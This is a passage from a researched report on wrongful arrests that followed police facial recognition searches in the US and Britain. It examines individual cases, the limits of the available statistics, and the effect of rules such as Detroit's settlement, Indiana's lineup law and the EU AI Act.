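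Yu and Wessler describe how it then became harder to tell where the name had come from. The bank's investigator told police in Montgomery County that facial recognition software had identified Williams, but not who had run the search or how. Messages to the other two counties described the identification only with the word "recognized" and called her a suspect in the Montgomery County case. A detective in either of those counties could easily have mistaken the result of a search by an unknown person for another police department's finding.

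The detectives compared the photographs and thought the women looked similar. Yu and Wessler say the detectives never checked whether Williams could have been in Maryland, although location-tagged social media posts placed her in Oklahoma. They also say the detectives ignored the name on a fraudulent cheque and concealed the face search from the court when applying for a warrant. In June 2021, guards at a military base found the warrants during a routine identity check. Williams spent six months in jails in Oklahoma and Maryland before prosecutors dropped the last charges. The ACLU is acting for her, and Yu and Wessler's account includes no reply from the police.

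Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, went to jail over bank frauds in and around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had searched Clearview AI's database with the photograph from a suspect's fake identity card. They passed Lipps's name to Fargo detectives, who wrongly assumed that the search had also included surveillance pictures, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, later pointed out that the photograph on a fake card may not show the person who carries it. West Fargo police said they lacked the evidence to charge anyone in their own case.

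Lipps's lawyer says a Fargo officer then looked at her social media, decided she was a good enough match and obtained a warrant. Zibolski said investigators also took "additional investigative steps independent of AI", but Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* reports that it was unclear what other evidence tied her to the crimes. An ACLU lawyer told A&E that police had the offender's fingerprints and DNA.

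Lipps is seeking $10 million from the city and the detective. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, her lawsuit alleges that she did not look like the woman in the video and that no witness from the banks identified her. In March 2026, after learning which picture West Fargo had used, Zibolski sent the surveillance pictures to the state's intelligence centre, which found other possible suspects.

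Zibolski acknowledged that his officers had overlooked steps, but he saw no sign of malice. He attributed the mistakes to "maybe a lack of knowledge or maybe an oversight", according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026). He apologised for the effect on public trust but not to Lipps, because the investigation was still open and prosecutors could bring the charges again.

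#### How long was Lipps in jail?

Lipps spent 163 days in custody, a little over five months. Officers in Tennessee arrested her on 14 July 2025. According to a police timeline in Prairie Public (2026), the jail in Cass County, North Dakota, booked her 108 days later, on 30 October, and she left it after another 55 days, on 24 December. News reports give figures of over three months, more than five months and nearly six, which cover different periods or round the same one differently.

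The parties dispute how much of that time resulted from the face search. According to FOX 9's *Tennessee grandmother jailed after AI facial recognition misidentifies her in fraud case*, Fargo police say Tennessee officers arrested her for a probation violation, and say they could not determine whether the violation or the extradition process kept her in Tennessee. Tennessee authorities told Cass County on 20 October, 98 days after the arrest, that she had agreed to extradition. But her lawyers told CNN they had seen a 14 July email informing North Dakota officials of her arrest.

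The 55 days Lipps spent in North Dakota are easier to explain. For the first 36, the Fargo detective did not know she was there, because the jail had no simple way to notify him. On 12 December prosecutors told him the defence had produced evidence that might clear her. Bank records placed her in Tennessee at the time of the frauds, and the charges were dropped 11 days later.

### A burglary in Milton Keynes

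Police arrested Alvi Choudhury in January 2026 for a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes. Software had matched the footage with his custody photograph, and a Thames Valley Police officer had compared the pictures. Officers from a different force, Hampshire, went to his home in Southampton. He offered them evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime, but they took him into custody anyway. He spent close to ten hours there, according to Wilding and Booth in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, much of it waiting for Thames Valley officers to come and question him.

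Choudhury was 26 and had a beard. He says the man in the footage looked about 18 and had no facial hair, a bigger nose and lighter skin. He also says the officers who came to interview him told him they had realized he was not the suspect when they looked at the footage and his picture.

Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. A spokesperson said the investigating officers had relied on their own visual assessment after the match, and that racial profiling played no part. If Choudhury's account is right, officers from the same force looked at him and reached the opposite conclusion. The investigating officers made the first assessment straight after the software suggested him, when people are most inclined to agree with it. Choudhury is claiming damages for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law,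 according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*.

### Pictures that may not show the offender

An offender used a dating account to send the photographs that led police to Nick, the Jacksonville supermarket manager. The photographs did not match the account's profile picture. The Florida Trib reports that the account belonged to a man who had already pleaded guilty to the same offence. Investigators had caught him in 2018 by checking his phone number as well as the pictures he sent.

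This time they obtained a warrant for Nick. He spent a night in jail, and a court then ordered him to live apart from his two children, one of them seven months old. The case cost his family $45,000 in lost wages and legal fees. The sheriff's office did not respond to The Florida Trib's detailed questions.

In another case involving a fake identity card, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office accused Jalil Richardson of selling a stolen car. The seller had shown the buyer a fake Georgia card. Some reports say a deputy matched Richardson with surveillance pictures, while McConvey, citing the broadcaster WSOC-TV, says the deputy compared the video with the card. McConvey also notes that the original story does not specify whether the card used Richardson's face.

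If the card carried a stolen photograph of Richardson, the software may have matched it correctly, as it did with Nick. If the card showed the seller, the 85 percent score was an ordinary false match. The buyer and his brother both picked Richardson from photo lineups, but this doesn't settle whose face was on the card, because the buyer had seen both the seller and the card and could have remembered either face. It is also unclear whose face was on the card in Lipps's case.

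Richardson spent about a month in jail in North Carolina and 50 more days in Jacksonville, Atlanta Black Star reports. Gizmodo adds that he lost his job, his car and his home.

### The nine cases compared

The entries for Dillon, Kimberlee Williams, Lipps and Choudhury rest partly on what they or their lawyers allege. Yu and Wessler do not say how long Trevis Williams was in custody.

| Person | What the software returned | Fact that contradicted it | Who overlooked it | Time in custody |
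|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams | His expired licence photograph, ninth of 243 | Current licence photograph on neither list | State police analyst | About 30 hours |
| Porcha Woodruff | A false match | She was eight months pregnant | Detroit police | 11 hours |
| Trevis Williams | A false match | Eight inches taller, 70 pounds heavier | New York police | – |
| Robert Dillon | A "93% match" | Lived 300 miles from a restaurant where the suspect was a regular | Jacksonville Beach investigator (alleged) | One night |
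| Kimberlee Williams | A name from an unknown searcher | Posts placed her in Oklahoma | Detectives in three Maryland counties (alleged) | Six months |
| Angela Lipps | A match to the picture on a fake card | Bank records placed her in Tennessee | Fargo detective | 163 days |
| Alvi Choudhury | His custody photograph | Beard, apparent age, work meetings in Southampton | Thames Valley and Hampshire officers (alleged) | Close to 10 hours |
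| Nick | The right man for the photographs | The offender's profile picture showed someone else | Jacksonville Sheriff's Office | One night |
| Jalil Richardson | An "85 percent match" | Time cards placed him at work | Jacksonville Sheriff's Office | About 80 days |

### Was it the software or the police?

McConvey blames the police, because a false match does no harm unless they act on it. Yu and Wessler blame the technology as well, because a lookalike misleads the officers and witnesses who are supposed to catch the mistake.

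In at least six of the nine cases, the software returned the wrong person. A search without a threshold always returns somebody, so this is not necessarily a malfunction. A better algorithm would most plausibly have helped Choudhury, because the planned replacement for Britain's Cognitec software made fewer errors with Asian faces. Dillon's case is less encouraging because FACESNXT uses algorithms from Idemia, which supplies that replacement. If FACESNXT produced the 93 percent score, a leading supplier's product did not prevent the error, although the version is unknown and the picture was very poor.

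Nick's arrest was entirely the investigators' failure, but most of the others also required a false match. Without one, police in Jacksonville Beach would have had no reason to suspect a crabber in Fort Myers. The judge might well have refused the warrant if the application had included the plate search, the phone call and the manager's remark about a regular customer. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told CNN that such cases are usually "a technology and people problem". The two failures are also connected, as Yu and Wessler argue, and police leave that out when they describe these cases simply as human error.

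Information also got lost when one organisation passed a result to another, and each time the result looked more certain to the recipient than it had to the person who first produced it. The Jacksonville Beach investigator apparently received a score without a candidate list, two Maryland counties received a name without being told where it came from, and Fargo's detectives did not know which picture West Fargo had searched with. Similarly, the Baltimore County principal missed the cancellation of the gun alert.

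In five of the nine cases, the people who made the arrest had not worked on the investigation. They had a warrant or a request from elsewhere and could not judge the evidence behind it, as the deputy told Dillon. Investigators should be more careful when a suspect lives hundreds of miles from the crime. The distance also made the mistake slower to correct, because the suspect had to wait for extradition or for officers to travel. The text messages, bank records and time cards that supported Dillon, Lipps and Richardson already existed, but the suspects or their lawyers had to produce them after the arrest.

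Investigators can fairly reply that these failures look more obvious afterwards than they did at the time. The known cases also include only those in which the checks failed. When a detective rings an employer, confirms an alibi and drops a false match, there is no arrest and usually no news report. The nine cases can therefore explain how wrongful arrests happen, but not how often detectives prevent them.

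### How many cases are there?

Counts of wrongful arrests in the United States published in 2026 range from nine to more than two dozen. The ACLU's count is the easiest to check because it includes names. Its April list, by Yu and Wessler, had fourteen people. The earliest case was that of Nijeer Parks, whom New Jersey police arrested in February 2019 without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else. Richardson's case became public in June and brought the total to fifteen, the number in both versions of Dillon's complaint.

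The other figures mostly reflect different starting points or mistakes:

- The Federation of American Scientists counted "at least nine" as of March. This is a minimum, so it does not contradict a longer list.
- Biometric Update called Dillon the fifteenth person, but he was already among the ACLU's fourteen.
- Adam Schwartz of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called Richardson's the fourteenth known case, according to Futurism. That is one fewer than the ACLU's count.
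- News4JAX (2026) attributed a figure of more than two dozen since 2019 to Dillon's lawyers. Their own complaint gives fifteen, so the higher number is either an error or uses a broader definition.

A total also depends on what counts as a case. The ACLU counts arrests by American police after an erroneous search result. This excludes Nick, because the software recognised him correctly, and people in Britain, such as Choudhury and a man whom South Wales Police held for 13 hours and later paid damages. It also excludes disputed cases, such as that of Willie Allen Lynch, whom Jacksonville police arrested in 2015 over a $50 drug sale after a search with a poor picture. Lynch maintained that the match was false, but, according to Dillon's complaint, the courts did not give him enough access to evidence about the system to challenge it.

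Every total is also out of date, because wrongful arrests can take years to become public. Kimberlee Williams's arrest was first publicly reported nearly five years after it happened. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail over an assault in the St. Louis area, and his case took more than three years to become public. Arrests from 2025 and 2026 may still be coming to light in 2030.

Some people may never complain about a face recognition search because nobody has told them about it. The Perpetual Line-Up, an investigation by Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy and Technology, reports that in 2016 the public defender's office in Pinellas County said the sheriff had never disclosed the use of face recognition in the evidence the defence is entitled to see. When asked whether his office audited searches for misuse, the sheriff replied, "No, not really." Practice may have changed since then.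 But Big Brother Watch reports that Britain's policing inspectorate recently found that forces still do not record how they use retrospective searches, so people could become suspects without any documented reason.

### Why no error rate follows

New York police alone made 2,878 arrests from face searches in the first five years they used the technology, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Fifteen documented wrongful arrests in seven years may sound like very few by comparison. Defenders can reasonably cite the New York figure as evidence that searches produce many leads, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because it includes any wrongful arrests that nobody has discovered.

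Dividing known wrongful arrests by the number of searches would tell us little, as Florida's figures show. According to Dillon's original complaint, FACESNXT handles more than 8,000 searches a month, or about 192,000 in two years. Three of the ACLU's fifteen cases, those of Dillon, Richardson and Beau Burgess of Orlando, involve Florida police and fall within about two years. That would be one known wrongful arrest per 64,000 searches if all three cases involved FACESNXT searches, which is not established.

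But most searches presumably lead to no arrest, and the risk that matters to a suspect is the share of arrests that are wrong. This depends on two numbers that the public does not have. The results for some assumed values are:

| Searches that lead to an arrest | If the public knows of every wrongful arrest | If the public knows of one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 arrest in 6,400 is wrong | 1 arrest in 640 is wrong |
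| 1 in 100 | 1 arrest in 640 is wrong | 1 arrest in 64 is wrong |

Wrongful arrests like these three could be rare or routine, and we can't determine which from either the critics' list or the police's arrest figures.

The list cannot measure bias either. Yu and Wessler note that most of the people on it are Black, though Dillon, Lipps and Kimberlee Williams are white. Bias in the software could explain this, but so could the mix of people whom police search for or whose photos they keep in their galleries. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would also need the records of searches that ended without an arrest.

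## Do rules that call a match "only a lead" work?

According to the ACLU of Maryland, American police policies have long included a warning that a match cannot by itself establish identity or probable cause, and the same warning is standard on the reports that investigators receive with a search result. In most of the known wrongful arrests, police had received this warning.

In Britain a match counts as intelligence, not evidence. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) says that the investigating officer will consider all the available evidence and "follow up all reasonable enquiries as in any normal investigation".

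To follow the rule, an investigator has to treat the name much like an anonymous tip and look for evidence that does not depend on the person's face. In Alvi Choudhury's case, a call to his employer might have been enough.

Investigators can easily comply with the rule without finding independent evidence, because it forbids an arrest based on a match alone but doesn't specify what else is needed. They can compare the two photographs or show the candidate to a witness, but both steps rely on the same resemblance that produced the match.

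Detroit had a fairly strict version of the rule. In 2019 its civilian oversight board, the Board of Police Commissioners, limited face searches to violent crimes and home invasions and required a supervisor to approve each match, BridgeDetroit reports. Officers could never arrest someone on the basis of a match alone, and they could lose their jobs for breaking the policy. More than three years later, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff after a face search and a photo lineup.

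Failures like this cannot show how often the rule works. Asking officers whether they know the rule and inspecting whether they follow it are more informative, and Britain did both in 2026.

### What British inspectors found

The policing inspectorate, HMICFRS, found that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a potential match from retrospective facial recognition. Its report, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, was published in November 2026 after inspectors visited seven police forces and the agency in March and April. The inspectorate also called the technology a valuable and proportionate tool when police use it appropriately.

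Less experienced investigators were also more likely to request a search, according to Biometric Update, so the officers most likely to use the software tended to understand its limits least. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the report as saying that, in a small number of cases, officers' heavy reliance on the software "led to inappropriate investigative action". Police had also submitted blurred pictures and frames with several faces, according to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, which cites The Guardian.

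The Home Office published a survey of Police National Database users alongside the inspection. The survey received 779 responses, from 13 percent of those eligible. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of the officers were wrong or unsure about this. Nearly two thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year.

These figures may not hold for all of the roughly 6,000 eligible users, because people who answer a survey may know more about the subject than people who ignore it. The one-third figure also combines officers who were wrong with officers who were unsure, and an unsure officer may at least ask a colleague. But most of the training is for the database's users, and the investigators who receive their results often get less.

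#### Who checks the searches?

Forces are supposed to audit 1 percent of their facial recognition records. LBC reports figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council for England and Wales:

| What the force did | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than required | 10 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
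| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

Two forces did the audit as required, and another ten did more than they had to. The other 31 either could not do it or did not show that they had. Even if every force complied, the audits would cover only about 3,000 of the more than 300,000 retrospective searches that British police make each year.

Poor records may also explain why the inspectors could not determine whether bias in the Cognitec algorithm had contributed to any wrongful arrests. To trace an arrest to that bias, they would have needed records of the pictures police searched with, the candidates and scores the software returned, and what officers did next. Many forces did not even have enough information to judge whether searches helped them solve crimes.

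The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has completed five audits of police facial recognition. Its *Facial recognition in policing* reports that forces generally had a documented legal basis for using it, and that they complied better in live than in retrospective use. Greater Manchester Police received only a "limited" rating for retrospective use, because it had no policy on searching the Police National Database and had not defined who was responsible for what. The ICO made 107 recommendations. Forces accepted 93 fully and 14 partly, according to Biometric Update.

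These audits covered policies, records and training, so they do not measure how often detectives check an alibi before an arrest. But a force with no policy on searches will struggle to enforce a rule about the results.

Chief Constable Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the database for the police chiefs' council, replied that work on the inspectors' recommendations had already begun and repeated that searches provide "investigative leads, not evidence". Police have been able to run face searches on the database since 2013. The inspectors want every force to have a policy by mid-2027 and mandatory training by that December.

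### Detroit's stricter rule

In 2024 Detroit settled Robert Williams's lawsuit. It agreed to pay him $300,000 and to change its procedures, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) lists the new requirements, which include:

- Police may not hold a lineup because of a match alone. They need independent and reliable evidence that links the suspect to the crime.
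- A match and a witness's pick together are not enough for an arrest warrant. The detective must document other evidence that establishes probable cause, and two supervisors must approve it.
- Analysts must record the quality of the probe image, and how many other photographs of the candidate were in the database but did not come up.
- If prosecutors charge anybody in the case, police must give them the search forms, which may then reach the defence.

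The 2019 policy required a supervisor to approve the match, but supervisors now have to approve the evidence apart from the match, which is a much more useful check. In Williams's case, the record of missing photographs would have included his current driving licence picture.

The settlement also changes how police run lineups. Witnesses see one photograph at a time, say how confident they are and must not learn that software suggested anybody. Police may not use the photograph that the software returned, but a different photograph of a lookalike still shows the resemblance, so this rule would not have helped Woodruff. According to Argueta and colleagues, the software returned an old booking photograph of her, but police put her driving licence photograph in the lineup, and the victim picked it.

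A federal court can enforce the ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) for four years. The agreement also bars the city from proposing weaker rules during that time, which ends in 2028.

#### The 91 percent fall

Detroit police ran nine face searches in 2025, which BridgeDetroit reports as a 91 percent drop from 2023. That implies about 100 searches in 2023. The department credits its stricter policy, and an ACLU lawyer agrees that the policy is "having the intended impact".

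The policy took effect in August 2024, but the monthly rate of searches had already fallen by at least half. Police ran 28 searches in all of 2024. Even if all of them took place before August, that would be four a month, compared with about eight a month in 2023. Publicity about Woodruff's arrest and the lawsuits may have made detectives cautious, or they may have anticipated the new policy.

One of the nine searches in 2025 produced a lead, while about 60 percent of 115 requests in 2020 produced a possible match. Nine searches are too few to show why the rates differ, and a lead may be wrong. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2026) records no searches in the first 25 days of January, and so no violations of the policy.

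Detroit police now run very few searches, so few people are likely to be wrongly arrested because of one. In that sense the settlement has worked. But the department has no figures on how many searches led to an arrest or conviction, and nobody can say which crimes it might have solved with the searches it didn't run. The department has completed the audit of past warrants that the settlement required. The audit could show how many earlier cases relied on a match alone, but a spokesperson could not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary of the findings.

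### Other ways to restrict a match

#### Indiana's rule on lineups

The Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2026) bars police from holding a lineup after using facial recognition to identify a suspect, unless other evidence supports a belief that the suspect committed the crime. The law took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025), although Argueta and colleagues date it to 2026.

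Argueta and colleagues think that such a law might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests, and they name nine people whom witnesses wrongly picked from lineups after a face search. The rule does not help when police skip the lineup and go straight to a warrant, as Angela Lipps alleges they did in her case. The phrase "other evidence" also allows weak evidence, such as an investigator's opinion that the faces look alike. The Florida Senate bill *SB 1202* (2026) is slightly stricter because it requires a basis "independent of the use of facial recognition technology".

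#### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act restricts live recognition much more than searches of stored images. Article 5 bars police from using live recognition in public places except to find missing people, victims of certain crimes or suspects in listed serious crimes, or to prevent terrorist attacks or imminent threats to life. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. These limits have applied since 2 February 2025. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* notes that the law also bars decisions that harm a person legally if they rest solely on the system's output.

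Article 14 adds a two-person check for identification at a distance, from live or stored images. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent and trained people have separately confirmed it. However, there is a large exemption for police, border and asylum authorities where EU or national law considers the check disproportionate.

Police will also need approval for some searches of stored images, but not when they first try to identify a potential suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. Most of the American wrongful arrests began with this kind of initial search.

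The two-person check is not yet in force because the EU has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Those duties will apply to remote biometric identification from 2 December 2027.

The experiments on reviewers suggest that adding a second reviewer helps only if the second does not know the first one's answer. Even then, both may accept the same close lookalike.

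#### Which arrests would these rules have stopped?

The following table assumes that police obeyed each rule and that the accounts of the cases given earlier are correct.

| Case | Indiana's lineup rule | Detroit's settlement | Two-person check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Dillon | Would have blocked the lineup | Would have blocked the lineup and the warrant | Might have let the match through |
| Angela Lipps | No effect without a lineup | Would have blocked the warrant unless police had other evidence | Might have let the match through |
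| Alvi Choudhury | No effect without a lineup | Would have required other evidence, if Britain applied it to arrests without a warrant | Might have let the match through |
| Nick | No effect without a lineup | Would have required evidence that he sent the messages | Would have let the match through, because it was correct |

Detroit's rule works best because it requires evidence about the crime, whereas a second reviewer only examines the face again. It is also the hardest for investigators to follow, because they may have no other evidence when they receive a name.

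#### Stops and outright bans

A rule about arrests does little to protect someone whom police stop in the street after a live facial recognition alert. Metropolitan Police officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge in 2024 because the system had wrongly matched him to someone on a watchlist. Thompson and the director of Big Brother Watch challenged the force's policy through judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. They argued that the policy gave officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for. That objection is to how police decide to scan a crowd, so it would still apply if officers corroborated every alert before making an arrest.

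A ban prevents false matches instead of relying on police to catch them. In 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to bar its police from using facial recognition. But one department's ban doesn't stop another department from giving it a name. Fargo's detectives acted on a search by West Fargo police, and Michigan State Police run searches for local agencies that ask for them. To prevent this, a city also has to ban its police from using the results of searches run by others.

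### The case for police use

The Home Office factsheet cites a South Wales Police study which found that identifying someone takes about 14 days without retrospective facial recognition and typically minutes with it. That speed can matter a great deal in violent cases. South Wales Police used the technology on CCTV images to arrest Craig Walters within 48 hours of his attack on a woman he had followed off a bus, and a court jailed him for life in 2021.

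A search can also protect privacy because, as HMICFRS points out, it can spare police from circulating a suspect's picture through the media. A media appeal exposes the person to the public before anyone has established what they did, and the people who call in with names can also be wrong.

The Metropolitan Police made 962 arrests using live facial recognition in the year to September 2025, according to Biometric Update. The Conversation reports that the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, has credited the technology with 1,700 arrests by the force in total. The Met says its cameras in Croydon, south London, scanned almost half a million people and raised only one false alert. Statewatch objects in *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* that the force had not released the full evaluation.

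These benefits are substantial if the software caused them, but the figures do not show how often it did. The 14 days and the minutes measure how long it takes to get a name, not to confirm it. If the name is wrong, the investigation may lose more time than the search saved. The two groups of cases may also differ, since those that take two weeks could be the ones with the worst pictures.

The 962 arrests include people whom officers might have found anyway, for example at home. They may not all have led to convictions, and the government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live facial recognition. The number also leaves out people whom police stopped by mistake and released.

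A figure for live use doesn't show that retrospective searches are reliable. For retrospective searches, the inspectors found that forces "couldn't clearly show performance improvements". The College of Policing's *Retrospective facial recognition (RFR) to identify suspects of acquisitive crime* (2025) lists a scheme in Cheshire as "Untested".

A fair comparison would track similar cases with and without a face search and count the offenders convicted, the innocent people questioned or arrested, and the hours police worked. Until someone makes this comparison, the individual successes are good evidence that the technology can solve serious crimes, but they don't show how many it solves that police would otherwise have left unsolved.

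### Ban, restrict or expand?

#### The argument for a ban

Privacy International (2026) argues that governments should first ask whether police need the technology at all, and should prohibit technologies that pose too grave a harm. Gikay (2026), a legal scholar at Brunel University, reports that Matthew Ryder, who led a review of biometric law, wants a blanket ban in public places, and that Pete Fussey, Daragh Murray and Big Brother Watch want a moratorium until proper rules exist.

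The history of the lead-only rule gives supporters of a ban a strong argument. The officers who have to enforce the rule are the same ones who want an arrest, and people outside the case may never hear of a breach. Williams told reporters that he would prefer Detroit police "not use [facial recognition] at all". Police using live facial recognition also scan huge numbers of people whom nobody suspects of anything, however accurate the software is.

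Michigan State Police reply that a ban would force examiners to compare images by hand, "resulting in lengthy, inefficient, and costly investigations". A ban would also leave detectives relying on eyewitnesses and public appeals, which can send innocent people to jail too. These arguments are strong for murders and rapes with no other leads, but much weaker for a shoplifting case like Williams's, because solving a few thefts hardly justifies the risk of jailing an innocent person.

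#### The argument for strict conditions

In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, Liberty, a British civil liberties group, proposes banning live recognition by default and allowing it only for a serious need and with independent authorisation. Big Brother Watch accepts that retrospective searches may have a place if the law limits them as it limits DNA and fingerprints. Strict conditions could preserve the most important searches and require proof before an arrest.

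Police may object that the conditions amount to a ban in practice, and Detroit's nine searches partly support this. Victoria Camille, one of the city's police commissioners, sees so few searches as a good thing and wants them to be "the last resort". Critics of the technology can object that the conditions still depend on police following them. Most British forces could not show that they had done the audit they were already supposed to do. Detroit's agreement partly addresses this problem, because a judge can enforce it and the forms go to prosecutors.

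#### The argument for wider use

The consultancy Leapwise Advisory argues for a coordinated national expansion of live facial recognition (Jacques, 2025, *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*). The UK government plans to increase the number of live facial recognition vans from ten to 50 and has pledged £26 million for a national system. Better algorithms are central to the case for expansion. They reduce false matches before any officer sees them, so they help even when the officer is careless. The good results for Idemia's software make this a serious argument.

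But expansion can cancel some of the gain. The Conversation reports that the 16 algorithms at the top of NIST's leaderboard miss fewer than 1 percent of people when false positives are held at 0.3 percent. If British police made 300,000 searches a year with that false positive rate, and nine in ten were for people not in the gallery, about 800 searches would return the wrong person. Poor pictures could change that number a lot. Police would have to catch each of those errors through the kind of follow-up that the inspectors found unreliable.

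Public opinion favours police use of facial recognition, with conditions. Home Office research in 2025 found 64 percent of people in favour and 11 percent opposed, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology office. This support is relevant to whether police should have the technology, but it doesn't protect the few people the technology misidentifies.

The government plans to expand police facial recognition and add new controls. In November 2026 it announced a law that would require forces to have independent evidence that their software does not discriminate, and would let a regulator pause its use. Simon Randall, who runs the privacy software company Pimloc, complained that "promising safeguards isn't the same as spelling them out". For innocent suspects, the most important detail is what police must know besides the match before they arrest someone, which cannot be settled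 by independently testing the software.

Deleting old photographs would also help, because not being in the gallery protects an innocent person better than any lead-only rule. The inspectors found that searches included custody images police should have deleted under existing rules. Biometric Update reports that Merseyside Police have held off using facial recognition because of concerns about some 300,000 such pictures.

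### What evidence remains without the match?

Eurasia Review proposes a test that any police force could use, which is to remove the software's suggested name from the case file and ask what reliable evidence still connects that person to the crime.

The case against Dillon fails. The restaurant manager picked him from a lineup, but police had put him there because of the match, and the distance to his home counted against him. The case against Kimberlee Williams fails too if, as her lawyers say, detectives relied on how similar the women looked. Two witnesses picked Jalil Richardson, but their choices also depended on his looks.

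The test also works when the software is right. In Nick's case the photographs did show him, but without the match police had nothing to connect him to the dating account. A rule that only required police to check whether the identification was correct would not have revealed this.

The test would exclude almost all evidence if applied too literally. Police might compare a suspect's fingerprints with those at the scene only because a face search gave them the name. If the prints match, the search led police to that evidence, but the match does not depend on the suspect's face, as a witness's pick from a lineup does. A more sensible test is whether the evidence would be just as convincing if the suspect looked nothing like the person in the picture.

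The remaining evidence also has to be strong enough. Suppose a search returns a man who lives in the same city as the thief and drives the same common make of car that a witness saw. Both facts are independent of his face, but thousands of other people share them. A detective who searches a long candidate list for someone with a local address will often find one, even if the thief isn't on it. Stolen goods in the man's flat would be far better evidence, because few innocent people would have them.

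For a live alert, police need to apply the test differently. If a court has already issued a warrant for a person on the watchlist, the evidence of the crime predates the alert. Officers have to establish that the person they stopped is the one named in the warrant, and identity documents or fingerprints can do that better than a second look at the photograph.
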